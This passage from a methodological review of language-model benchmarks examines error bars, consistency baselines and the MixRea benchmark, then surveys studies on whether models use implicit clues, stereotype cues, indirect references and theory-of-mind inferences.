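Accuracy is harder because answers on the same story are not separate pieces of evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. The calculation starts with the number of right answers in each group and subtracts the number expected at the overall accuracy. Then it squares these differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the total number of items. Three ways of getting nine of twelve items right on four stories show the effect:

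| Items right on each story | Consistency | Ordinary standard error of accuracy | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 2 | 25% | 12.5 points | 7.2 points |
| 3, 3, 2, 1 | 50% | 12.5 points | 13.8 points |
| 3, 3, 3, 0 | 75% | 12.5 points | 21.7 points |

Accuracy is 75% in every row. The clustering that raises consistency also makes the accuracy less certain. In the last row the answers on each story are all right or all wrong, so the twelve items provide only as much evidence as four. (Four stories are far too few for a real estimate.)

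Miller applied both methods to results from Anthropic's models. On the high-school part of RACE, with 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages, the clustered error was only 1.10 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages each, it was 1.88 times as large, and on the reading test DROP it was 3.05 times as large. When groups are of equal size, these ratios follow a simple rule:

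ratio² = 1 + (k − 1) × correlation between answers in a group

By this rule, the correlation is about 0.1 for the RACE passages and 0.28 for the translations of the same math problem. The estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MixRea, one quarter to one third, is close to the figure for translations. It is higher than the figure for RACE, even though RACE has almost exactly as many items per passage as MixRea has per story. These comparisons are only rough because the models differ. A correlation of one third would widen the margin on Gemini's accuracy from ±1.9 to about ±2.6 points.

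Researchers often leave these corrections out. *Messing* (2026) found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The paper *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reanalyzes a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighboring models are not statistically significant.

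Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of test results and found that both ordinary and clustered error bars were unreliable on benchmarks with few questions. For simple percentages, they recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. If a model got one of 196 stories fully right, the usual formula would give an interval of −0.5% to 1.5% for its consistency, while the Wilson interval would be 0.1% to 2.8%.

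The baseline has a margin of error too, since it depends on the measured accuracy. To estimate how much the difference between consistency and baseline varies, a researcher can draw whole stories at random from the results, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original. The researcher then recalculates the accuracy, the baseline and the consistency, and does all of this several thousand times. The researcher has to draw whole stories because drawing single items would break up the groups.

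### Reporting consistency beside its baseline

A paper that reports a consistency rate should also report the baseline and the number of groups of each size, so that readers can check the calculation. For example, the human panels on *Possible Stories* have a consistency of 76.5% against a baseline of 76.5%, on 196 stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro on MixRea has 42.8% against a baseline of roughly 27 to 34%, on 673 stories, and the exact group sizes would reduce that range to a single number. Johnson and Marasović proposed a related measure in 2023 called "relative consistency", which compares a model's consistency with the values that other models of the same accuracy could have.

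## MixRea: a benchmark that mixes stated and unstated information

Cai and colleagues published MixRea in May 2026 to test whether language models overlook facts in a text when the question directs them elsewhere. They took the idea from inattentional blindness, people's tendency to miss something in plain view while focused on another task. They suspect that models acquire a similar weakness from training on text that people prefer, and they present MixRea's low consistency rates as evidence of it. But every item in MixRea asks for two things, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model overlooked anything.

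### How an item is made

Each item combines two questions about the same *Possible Stories* story. The two questions must have different correct endings. One stays as the question, and GPT-4o writes the other into the story as a condition, as in the example of Cindy's crows. Each answer option joins two events. The explicit part answers the question, and the implicit part follows from the condition in the story.

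Suppose the story mentions the crows and the question is "What is most likely to happen if Cindy improves the fence?" The correct option has to include both the improved fence and the damage to the vegetables. These invented options illustrate the four kinds that MixRea uses:

| Kind of option | Example | Explicit part | Implicit part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | Cindy puts spikes on the fence, but something still eats the vegetables. | Right | Right |
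| Implicit part contradicted | Cindy puts spikes on the fence, and no animal touches the vegetables. | Right | Wrong |
| Explicit part wrong | Cindy leaves the fence as it is, and something eats the vegetables. | Wrong | Right |
| Implicit part unrelated | Cindy puts spikes on the fence, and a neighbor paints a shed. | Right | Wrong |

The researchers checked the items with language models and by hand. They ended up with 2,246 items on 673 stories, which they sorted into nine types of reasoning.

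MixRea's items differ in which clues they combine, but it doesn't measure what share of the facts in each item is stated, so its results can't show how accuracy changes as that share grows.

Joining two endings can also produce an awkward answer, because the endings in *Possible Stories* are alternatives. Spikes on the fence and damage by crows are compatible, but "The groundhogs eat the seedlings" and "Cindy has a good harvest" seem to conflict unless she plants again. A careful reader might notice every clue and still reject an option that joined these two. The manual checks presumably removed the worst cases.

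### Scores of 21 models

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 21 models that Cai and colleagues tested, with an accuracy of 67.9% and a consistency of 42.8%. The two figures are far apart partly because chance performance is lower for consistency. Random guessing would get 25% of the items right but only about 1% of the stories, if all stories had the same number of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore about 43 points above chance on accuracy and about 42 points above it on consistency. Its consistency also exceeds the independence baseline.

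The weakest model's score is unclear. The paper gives a minimum accuracy of 27%, but its error table implies about 38%. The difference could arise if replies that named no option counted against accuracy but were left out of the error table, or one of the figures could be a mistake.

It matters which figure is right, because a model can't score above 33% without some success on the implicit part. A model that always gets the explicit part right but guesses on the implicit part can rule out only the option with the wrong explicit part, so it picks the correct one of the other three a third of the time. A model with 38% accuracy must therefore have had some success on the implicit part, while a model with 27% might have had none.

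### What Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong

Each wrong option corresponds to one kind of error. Cai and colleagues treat choosing the unrelated event as ignoring the implicit information. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice | Share of items | Number of items | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 67.9% | 1,525 | – |
| Implicit part contradicted | 14.1% | 317 | 44% |
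| Explicit part wrong | 8.6% | 193 | 27% |
| Implicit part ignored | 9.4% | 211 | 29% |

Ignoring the implicit information accounts for 29% of the errors, slightly less than the third expected if the model had chosen among the wrong options at random. Getting the explicit part wrong is about as common, and chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the 18 items between them.

However, the labels don't show what the model noticed. Someone who forgets the crows has little reason to expect a neighbor to paint a shed, and would naturally choose the option in which no animal touches the vegetables. That option counts as a contradiction, so the 14.1% may include oversights as well as bad predictions about what crows do.

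The error table also shows that ignoring the implicit part explains only some of the failures counted in the consistency rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro got at least one item wrong in about 385 of the 673 stories. It ignored the implicit part on 211 items. Even if each of those items belonged to a different story, about 174 of the failed stories had no such error. So at least 45% of the failures came entirely from contradicting the implicit part or getting the explicit part wrong.

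### What a guesser would score

Adding up the rows of the error table gives separate scores for the explicit and implicit parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an option with the right explicit part on 91.4% of the items and the right implicit part on 76.5%. The model seems to have handled the question well and had trouble mainly with the story.

But the explicit part is right in three of the four options, and the implicit part is right in only two. A guesser would score 75% on the explicit part and 50% on the implicit part. The guesser would score 25% on the rate of ignoring the implicit part, where lower is better.

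A common correction puts the guesser at zero and a perfect score at 100%:

corrected score = (score − chance floor) ÷ (100% − chance floor)

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chance floor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit part right | 91.4% | 75% | 66% |
| Implicit part right | 76.5% | 50% | 53% |
| Both parts right | 67.9% | 25% | 57% |

The correction reduces the gap between the explicit and implicit scores from 15 points to 13 and makes the explicit score look much less impressive. But the last two rows can't both be right as estimates of the model's ability, because it can't solve both parts more often than it solves the implicit part.

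The formula goes wrong because it assumes a model either identifies the correct answer or guesses among all four options. A model that identifies only one part of the answer can still rule out some options. If it identifies only the implicit part, two options are left, one with the wrong explicit part. If it identifies only the explicit part, three are left, two with the wrong implicit part.

A better estimate takes this into account. Let e be the share of items on which the model knows the explicit part, and i the share on which it knows the implicit part. If knowing one part is unrelated to knowing the other, and the model guesses among the options it can't rule out, then:

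explicit part wrong = (1 − e) × i ÷ 2 + (1 − e) × (1 − i) ÷ 4

implicit part wrong = 2 × e × (1 − i) ÷ 3 + (1 − e) × (1 − i) ÷ 2

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the left-hand sides are 8.6% and 23.5%, which gives e ≈ 79% and i ≈ 63%. On these assumptions, the model worked out both parts on about half of the items and got its other correct answers through partial solutions and luck.

The gap of 16 points is close to the 15 points in the raw scores, so the model does seem to do worse on the implicit part. The raw scores are misleading mainly about the explicit part, where they show failures in 8.6% of the items but the estimate is 21%. In the raw scores, implicit failures are 2.7 times as common as explicit ones, but the estimate is about 1.8 times. Guessing alone would produce twice as many implicit errors as explicit ones because of how the options are made.

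Comparing the right option with one wrong option at a time avoids the problem of different floors, because a guesser would always score 50%:

| Right option compared with | How often Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the right option |
|---|---|
| Explicit part wrong | 89% |
| Implicit part ignored | 88% |
| Implicit part contradicted | 83% |

These percentages leave out items where the model chose neither of the two options. The model rejected the unrelated event about as reliably as it rejected a wrong answer to the question. Its extra difficulty with the implicit part came from options that contradict the hidden condition.

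### One fact or two, stated or unstated

To find out what makes the items hard, Cai and colleagues compared four versions of the task. In Cindy's case, the versions might look like this:

| Version | What the model has to work out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | What happens if Cindy improves the fence | High |
| Implicit only | What happens next, in a story that mentions crows | High |
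| Both stated | What happens if Cindy improves the fence and there are hungry crows nearby | Clearly lower |
| One stated, one not | What happens if Cindy improves the fence, in a story that mentions crows | Lowest |

The models could usually handle either fact on its own, including the unstated one. Their high accuracy on the implicit-only version is evidence that GPT-4o's edits usually supported the intended ending, since accuracy should have been low otherwise.

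Accuracy fell when a question involved two facts, even when both were stated. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign of a more general inattentional blindness that affects any task with several sources of information. This stretches the term, because inattentional blindness means missing something because attention is elsewhere, and that does not describe a wrong answer to a question that mentions the crows.

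Accuracy should fall somewhat whenever an answer has two parts. Suppose a model gets 90% of single questions right when the deciding fact is stated and 85% when it is not. If its errors on the two parts are unrelated, it will get both parts right on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the items with two stated facts, and on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the items with one of each. Its accuracy drops nine points from one stated fact to two, even though it is just as accurate on each part as before.

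Cai and colleagues also found that leaving a fact unstated lowered accuracy more when the models had to handle a stated fact as well. The same example predicts the opposite. The invented model does 5 points worse on an unstated fact than on a stated one when each stands alone, but only 4.5 points worse when the fact comes with a second one. Allowing for lucky guesses in MixRea's format would reduce the difference to about 4 points.

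This is the paper's best evidence for its interpretation, and multiplying error rates doesn't explain it. It is what one would expect if the question drew attention away from the story, but it does not rule out other causes. Stating a condition in the question also gives the model a hint that the condition matters, which it doesn't get otherwise, and this hint may be more useful when there are two things to consider.

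### Overlooking a clue or handling two tasks

Models can also do worse on a task simply because the prompt contains another task. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) picked tasks that each model had solved in all three separate attempts, then put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. The models made more errors than their error rates on the single tasks would predict. Claude Opus 5 lost about seven points on difficult science questions when it answered ten at once.

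The models also reasoned less about each task when there were more of them. The researchers counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the median case, the amount of reasoning per task followed this rule:

reasoning per task ÷ reasoning when alone = k^−0.54

Here k is the number of tasks in the prompt. With two tasks, each would get about 69% of its usual reasoning, but this is an extrapolation, since the smallest group in the experiment had three. All tasks lost roughly the same proportion of their reasoning, but those that needed long reasoning were affected worst, probably because less of it was unnecessary.

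This could explain the pattern in MixRea even if models notice the clue. Working out what the crows imply may take more reasoning than answering a direct question about the fence. If a model cuts its reasoning on both parts by the same proportion, its performance will drop more on the implicit part.

The effect may not be large enough. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues found no such drop on two sets of questions that need little reasoning, one with single-word factual answers and the other, StrategyQA, with yes-or-no answers. MixRea's everyday stories may be more like these questions than like difficult science questions. The drop also varied between models. On the full set of science questions, putting six in a prompt lowered accuracy by 9.7 points for Qwen3 14B but by only 0.9 for Claude Opus 5. These were also separate questions, each with its own answer, whereas a MixRea item requires one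 choice.

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, asked models about sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender." A model that relies on what usually happens will read this as saying that the bartender blended the cocktail. The models saw the sentences alone, with sums to ignore scattered among the words, or with sums to solve. Comparing these conditions separates the burden of a second task from the distraction of extra text.

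Solving the sums tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on the implausible sentences more than ignoring them did. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar tendency, but their accuracy stayed close to 100% throughout. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse when the sums were present, and having to solve them made no clear further difference.

MixRea has no equivalent of the version with sums to ignore. Its joined options are longer than single endings, and some models may find them harder just because of their length. A researcher could check this by taking a single question and adding the same harmless second event to every option. The options would then be as long as MixRea's, but the model would still have only one thing to work out.

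Other experiments do suggest that models fail to act on things they can recognize. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tests models on images paired with flawed requests, such as instructions that contradict the image or cannot be carried out. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.48% when asked directly about the flaw, but 31.49% when it had to bring up the flaw itself. The lower score may also reflect a tendency to comply with the user, since a model could notice that a request makes no sense and try to fulfill it anyway.

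Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, criticizes MixRea for counting a model's failure to use a clue as blindness without first checking, for each item, that the model can report the clue. Shin's own experiments include this check. One uses 64 invented radiology descriptions, each mentioning a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked to report everything significant, four models mentioned the second finding nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of the cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

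To measure the effect, Shin uses only the cases in which the model reported the finding under the open instruction:

gap = share reported under the open instruction − share reported under the narrow one

The first share is 100% by construction, so any gap must come from the instruction or from chance, not from an inability to recognize the finding. In a separate test on 24 of the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on MixRea, mentioned the second finding in at most 9% of cases when instructed to concentrate on the nodule or report nothing else. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96% of cases under the same kinds of instruction. In one reply, it evidently went beyond the narrow request on purpose, calling the finding something it "can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request".

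The other models may have noticed the finding and left it out because they were following instructions. Shin replies that people in experiments on inattentional blindness also miss things because of the task they are given. But those people usually don't know that there was anything to report, and a model's silence does not show whether it is in the same position. (Language models also did the marking, with spot checks by Shin.)

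Every option in MixRea includes an event that either fits the hidden condition or doesn't, so a model can't choose an answer that leaves the condition out. The radiology result therefore doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked clues in MixRea. Shin's method, however, would work well on MixRea. A researcher could give a model the two parts of each item separately, keep only the items on which it got both right, and then test it on the joined versions.

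The averages from the four versions can't replace this test. Suppose that, out of 100 items, a model gets 90 right on the explicit part alone, 85 on the implicit part alone and 68 on the joined version. It could have got both separate parts right on anywhere from 75 to 85 items. If all 68 correct joined answers are among these, the model fails the joined version of between 9% and 20% of the items whose parts it got right separately. Some of those failures would be random errors, which repeated runs would help to identify.

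### A prompt that questions every sentence

Cai and colleagues also tried to make models notice more. Their method, Potential Relation Completion Prompting, has three stages:

1. **Question generation.** The model writes extra questions about each sentence of the story, some about what might have led to the event and others about what might follow.
2. **Question selection.** The model goes through the story again and identifies the sentences that need an explanation or have further consequences. It keeps the questions about those sentences and drops the others.
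3. **Enhanced inference.** The model answers the original item with the remaining questions added to it.

For the sentence about the crows, the model might generate questions about why crows would come to the garden and what they might do there. The second question leads to the damaged vegetables. The method doesn't reveal which sentence contains the hidden condition, so the model still has to determine which of its questions matter.

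The researchers compared their method with two common prompting techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step, and one-shot prompting gives it one solved example. Their method worked better and improved accuracy for every model they tried, by roughly 1 to 5 points.

The smallest of these gains could be due to chance. If a new prompt changes whether the answer is right on 10% of 2,246 items, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about ±1.3 points, even before allowing for items that share a story. A gain of 5 points is well outside that margin.

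The researchers conclude that limited awareness of hidden connections is one cause of the errors. The gains are consistent with this, but the method also gives the model more text and more opportunity to reason. A fair comparison would add equally long questions about irrelevant details, such as the color of Cindy's fence. If those questions helped just as much, the improvement would have little to do with noticing the clue.

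Even a real gain of 5 points is small compared with the errors that remain. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an option with the wrong implicit part on 23.5% of the items. If most of these errors came from overlooking a sentence, prompting about every sentence should remove many of them. The models may have discarded the useful questions in the second stage, or they may have already used the clue but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

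### Untested answers and aging models

The main text of the paper gives no human score, so it is hard to say how far 67.9% is from what a careful reader would achieve. The human panels on *Possible Stories* chose the keyed ending 92.5% of the time. If their disagreements with the key were independent across questions, they would match the key on both questions in about 86% of pairs. This is a rough guide to human performance on MixRea, since its checks may have removed doubtful items and GPT-4o's edits may have introduced new ones.

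The edits are a particular concern because the answer key depends on them. Readers may draw different inferences from GPT-4o's wording. The researchers' own checks reduce this risk, but measuring how often people agree with the key would require a test with new readers.

The 21 models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do considerably better, though no one appears to have published MixRea results for them as of early December 2026. Cai and colleagues promised to release their data, but a copy of the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists no dataset.

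## Experiments that replace direct statements with indirect clues

MixRea moves a fact from the question into the story but still states it there. Other researchers have replaced the statement with a clue, so that a model has to infer the fact before using it. They report effects ranging from almost nothing to 60 percentage points. But some of the rewrites also changed the length of the text, the answer options or the kind of reasoning needed.

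### A label or a clue about a person's group

The largest drop comes from *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), a test of stereotyping adapted from BBQ. BBQ is a set of questions about pairs of people that can elicit stereotyped answers. In one item, an old man is talking to a younger man, and the question is which of them has trouble remembering things. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "Unknown". In the adapted version, the men are called Person A and Person B, and new sentences describe Person A's wrinkles and Person B's smooth skin.

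The researchers asked 110 online workers which group each of 140 candidate clues suggested, and kept the 60 on which the workers largely agreed. The clues cover age, gender, region, religion, caste and wealth.

Eight of the eleven models tested were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. When the text left the answer open, these eight were right 87% of the time with labels and 27% with clues. Random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time. The three closed models also did worse with clues: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 97% to 76%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 98% to 68%, and GPT-5-mini from 89% to 42%.

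These errors differ from the oversights that MixRea is meant to measure because a model has to notice the clue to make them. A model that overlooked the wrinkles would have no reason to pick either man and should give the correct answer, "Unknown".

The researchers also report a bias score, which for these items is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of opposite answers. Combined with accuracy, it gives the share of each kind of answer:

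stereotyped share = (1 − accuracy + bias score) ÷ 2

| Models and version | "Unknown" (right) | Stereotyped answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models, labels | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Eight open-weight models, clues | 27% | 52% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clues | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini, clues | 42% | 34% | 24% |

The open-weight models gave the stereotyped answer far more often than the opposite one, so the content of the clues affected their choices. GPT-5-mini's answers were more evenly split, and its main problem was picking someone at all.

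Two controls rule out the new format as the cause. Vedula and colleagues replaced the clues with irrelevant facts in one control, such as Person A having a blue pen, and left the clues out in the other. The open-weight models scored between 93% and 100% on both. However, a blue pen is obviously irrelevant to a question about memory, while wrinkles might look like a clue the test writer meant the model to use. A model may also recognize from a label like "old man" that the question is about stereotypes, which developers train models to avoid.

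The models could usually abstain once they had seen examples of how to do it. An instruction to be fair and five worked examples raised average accuracy on the items with clues to 89%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 56%.

Other items give enough information to answer the question, for instance by saying that Person A was helping Person B to remember a party. The open-weight models averaged 95% on these with labels and 96% with clues. This accuracy ignores "Unknown" answers, so it does not penalize a model for abstaining when it should have answered. Still, when the models did name someone, the clues rarely led them to contradict the text.

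### Indirect references and ordinary rewording

Replacing a direct statement with an indirect clue also rewords the question, and models can be sensitive to rewording alone. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, measured the effects of both rewording and indirectness while looking for signs that models had memorized test questions. They took 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. The paraphrase asks for the same knowledge in different words. The indirect version describes the main subjects instead of naming them, so it might refer to the French emperor who lost at Waterloo rather than to Napoleon.

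| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect | Paraphrase to indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | +4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | −8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | −7.3 |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% | −1.9 |

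Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points from the original to the indirect version, but 5.1 of those points were lost between the original and the paraphrase. Two models did better on the indirect questions than on the paraphrases. The remaining 1.9-point drop could easily be due to chance. If each model's result changed on a fifth of the questions, independently of the other models, the 95% margin on the average difference would be about ±3.7 points.

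The scores on the original questions are also uncertain. All the other accuracies in the table correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 96, but the original-question scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correspond to whole numbers out of 102. These two scores may come from a slightly different set of questions, which could explain why GPT-4o seems to improve so much on the paraphrases. A separate breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% on the originals rather than 61.5%. If 66.0% is right, accuracy fell by 9.6 points with the paraphrase and by 11.5 with the indirect version, but the difference between the two rewrites is still 1.9 points.

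DeepSeek-R1's scores are close to guessing, which is implausible for a strong reasoning model and may be due to an error in extracting its answers. Without DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rewrites shrinks to 0.8 points.

Reddy M and Karmakar take the drops in accuracy as a sign that models rely on familiar wording, but faulty rewrites would also lower accuracy. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on law questions and 2.1 points on history questions between the original and indirect versions. The researchers connect the large drop in law with memorized questions, but legal questions often depend on exact details, and a rewrite that loses one can change the right answer.

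### A missing link in a long text

Indirect wording can also make a fact harder to find. In a long text, a model can often locate the relevant sentence by looking for words from the question. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, removes that shortcut. In one example, a long book excerpt includes an added sentence saying that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade. To answer, a model has to know that Brandade contains fish and connect this with a sentence that mentions neither. There are no answer options, so the model has to supply a name.

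In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stating the missing information by adding a second sentence explaining that Brandade is a fish dish. They also tried an easier question, about fish-based meals rather than Brandade, without the extra sentence. In another set of items, one character was lactose intolerant and the question was who can't drink a cappuccino. The texts ranged from 10,000 to 1 million characters, and the models had to cite the lines that supported their answers.

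| Version | Average accuracy of eight commercial models |
|---|---|
| Easier question (fish-based meals) | 89% |
| Harder question (Brandade), link missing | 74% |
| Harder question (Brandade), link stated | 76% |

The first two averages are calculated from the researchers' detailed results, weighting each model equally. The researchers reported the third average themselves, and it appears to cover the same eight models. In this comparison, naming the ingredient in the question helped by 15 points, compared with only about 2 points for explaining the dish elsewhere in the text.

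The researchers also moved the sentence about the vegan, which confounds the comparison. In the first two versions it appeared at the start, a third of the way through, two thirds of the way through or at the end. In the third it was always in the middle, where models often use information poorly. The added sentence also puts the word "Brandade" back into the text, along with a character's name, which restores some of the word overlap that NoLiMa was designed to remove. If the name belongs to someone other than the vegan, it could also lead a model to the wrong answer.

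Many of the models probably already knew what Brandade was. GPT-4o cited the sentence about the character's diet in 71% of cases but the sentence about the dish in only 21%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern. If so, their main difficulty was finding the character, and explaining the dish does little to help with that.

Some open-weight models seem to have gained more. GLM-5.2 answered 54% of the harder questions correctly without the link and 79% with it, and GPT-OSS-120B went from 9% to 28%. The scores without the link cover only texts of up to 100,000 characters, while those with it cover all lengths. Longer texts are generally harder, so these figures may understate the benefit. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning did not improve, scoring 15% without the link and 12% with it.

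A further version tested whether models can use a link they could not have learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues replaced the true link in the second sentence with a false one, such as the claim that black coffee contains steamed milk, and told the models to answer only from the text. Average accuracy was 69%, seven points lower than with a true link. The models could therefore use the link in most cases, even when it contradicted what they had learned.

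The missing link lowered accuracy more in longer texts. When the same eight models answered without having to cite lines, the harder question lowered their accuracy by 13 points at 10,000 characters (from 98% to 85%) and by 24 points at 500,000 (from 84% to 59%). Each model's score at a given length is based on only 16 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

Asking for up to three sentences of explanation, with citations still required, also raised accuracy, by 12.3 points on the harder questions and 2.2 on the easier ones. The gain may come partly from another change to the prompt, which warned that some details might not be stated and that the model might need to infer the answer.

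### What someone knows and what they will do

A model can also infer a fact correctly and then fail to use it. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket cashier. Each story has three questions with two options each:

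- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay)
- She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes)

The first question is directly about Mary's knowledge, and the other two depend on that knowledge without mentioning it. Language models drafted the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three workers judged valid in every respect.

The strongest of the 21 models in the original test scored above 95% on the first question, but several of them scored at least 30 points lower on the second. o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, had the highest score on the second question, 84.1%.

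*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) repeated the test on three small open-weight models. It also tried a reminder, adding the first question and the model's own answer before the second or third question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | With reminder | Was it reasonable? | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 85.4% |
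| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 63.2% | 26.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 3.1% | 17.6% |

Random guessing would score 50% on every question. Llama's score of 28.9% is far lower, which means it made a systematic error and usually predicted that Mary would report mold she didn't know about.

GPT-oss-20B's perfect score on the first question may reflect a bias toward negative answers. The main character never knows about the mold, so the right answer is always that she is unaware of it. On the third question, the right answer is always that she acted reasonably. A model biased toward negative answers would do very well on the first question and very badly on the third, as GPT-oss-20B did. Stories in which the character does know about the mold would test for this bias.

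These results also show that overall accuracy can hide low consistency when a model nearly always fails one kind of question. GPT-oss-20B got 57.6% of all the questions right, which gives an independence baseline of 19% for groups of three. But it got the third question right on only 3.1% of the stories, so it can't have got all three right on more than 3.1%.

### Why a correct inference goes unused

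Saxena and colleagues consider whether the models lack the ability to predict a person's behavior from what they know, or have it but often fail to apply it. The effect of the reminder favors the second explanation for Llama, which gained 34 points on Mary's next action when reminded of a fact it could almost always infer. The same reminder added only 8 points on whether that action was reasonable.

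The reminder also adds text and hints that Mary's knowledge matters. As with the extra questions in MixRea, the researchers did not test an equally long but irrelevant version, so stating the fact may not account for the whole gain.

Solved examples had mixed effects. Showing Llama one solved question about what a character would do next raised its accuracy on such questions to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy on judging the action to 14.0%. The example may have helped the model reason about knowledge, or only taught it which kind of option tends to be right. Briefly training the models on such examples, as well as giving them the reminder, raised overall accuracy by a further 1.3 to 5.5 points.

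Stating the facts helped much less on DynToM, a benchmark that follows a character through five scenes and asks, among other things, how a belief changed between them. The researchers gave the models a table with the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for every scene. Overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B. Random guessing would give about 14%. The models evidently struggled to work out what changed even with the facts supplied, at least with this prompt.

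The gap between recognizing a mental state and using it was also much smaller outside *SimpleToM*, at most 14 points on DynToM and 9 on OpenToM, a third benchmark, compared with 21 to 72 on *SimpleToM*. Qwen did 7 points better on DynToM's questions about changes than on its questions about single scenes. These gaps are not directly comparable because the benchmarks use different questions and numbers of options.

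The scoring method may have made the models look weaker than they are. The researchers calculated which option each model assigned the highest probability, instead of letting it write an answer. This gave GPT-oss-20B, a reasoning model, no chance to reason first. The results may not apply to larger models or to models that reason before choosing.

### How large the effects are

The following figures put the direct version first, so a positive number means that a direct statement helped.

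| Study | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vedula and colleagues | Group label or clue, answer left open, open-weight models | +60 points |
| Vedula and colleagues | The same, but the text settles the answer | −1 point |
| Reddy M and Karmakar | Original question or indirect reference | +7 points |
| Reddy M and Karmakar | Paraphrase or indirect reference | +2 points |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Link stated in a long text or left out, commercial models | About +2 points |
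| Saxena and colleagues | Reminder or no reminder, next action | +5 to +34 points |
| Saxena and colleagues | Reminder or no reminder, judgment of the action | +8 to +15 points |

The effects are largest when the question suggests a particular wrong answer. A mention of wrinkles may lead models to answer from a stereotype, and models given the information about the mold may predict that Mary will report it. Describing Napoleon instead of naming him suggests no particular wrong answer and usually has little effect. The table doesn't establish a general rule, because its rows cover different models and tasks.

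### Controls for a fair rewrite

A fair test would separate the effect of indirectness from the other changes that come with a rewrite. Cindy's garden can serve as an example. The question is which ending is most likely, and the four endings stay the same, while one sentence in the story changes:

| Version | Sentence in the story |
|---|---|
| Direct | Hungry crows in the area often visited the garden. |
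| Equally direct paraphrase | Crows in search of food often came to the garden. |
| Indirect clue | Each morning Cindy found black feathers between the rows. |
| Irrelevant detail | Each morning Cindy found smooth pebbles between the rows. |

Comparing the original statement with an equally direct paraphrase shows how much accuracy changes with wording alone. Indirectness can explain a drop in accuracy only if the indirect clue lowers accuracy by more than this amount. In the MMLU experiment, wording alone accounted for most of the apparent effect of indirectness.

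All four sentences have nine or ten words, so none makes the story much longer. The version with the pebbles gives a model no reason to choose the ending in which something else eats the vegetables, so it also shows how often a model chooses that ending anyway. This version has no correct answer and should not count toward accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues used a similar control when they added a remark about the color of a couch. In long texts, the added sentence should also stay in the same position.

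The answer options should stay the same when the clue changes, because a model may otherwise respond to the new options instead. Vedula and colleagues had to replace "Old Person" and "Young Person" with "Person A" and "Person B", because the original options would have given away the men's ages. Their control with the blue pen also used the new options, so it is a better comparison for the clues than the original BBQ items are.

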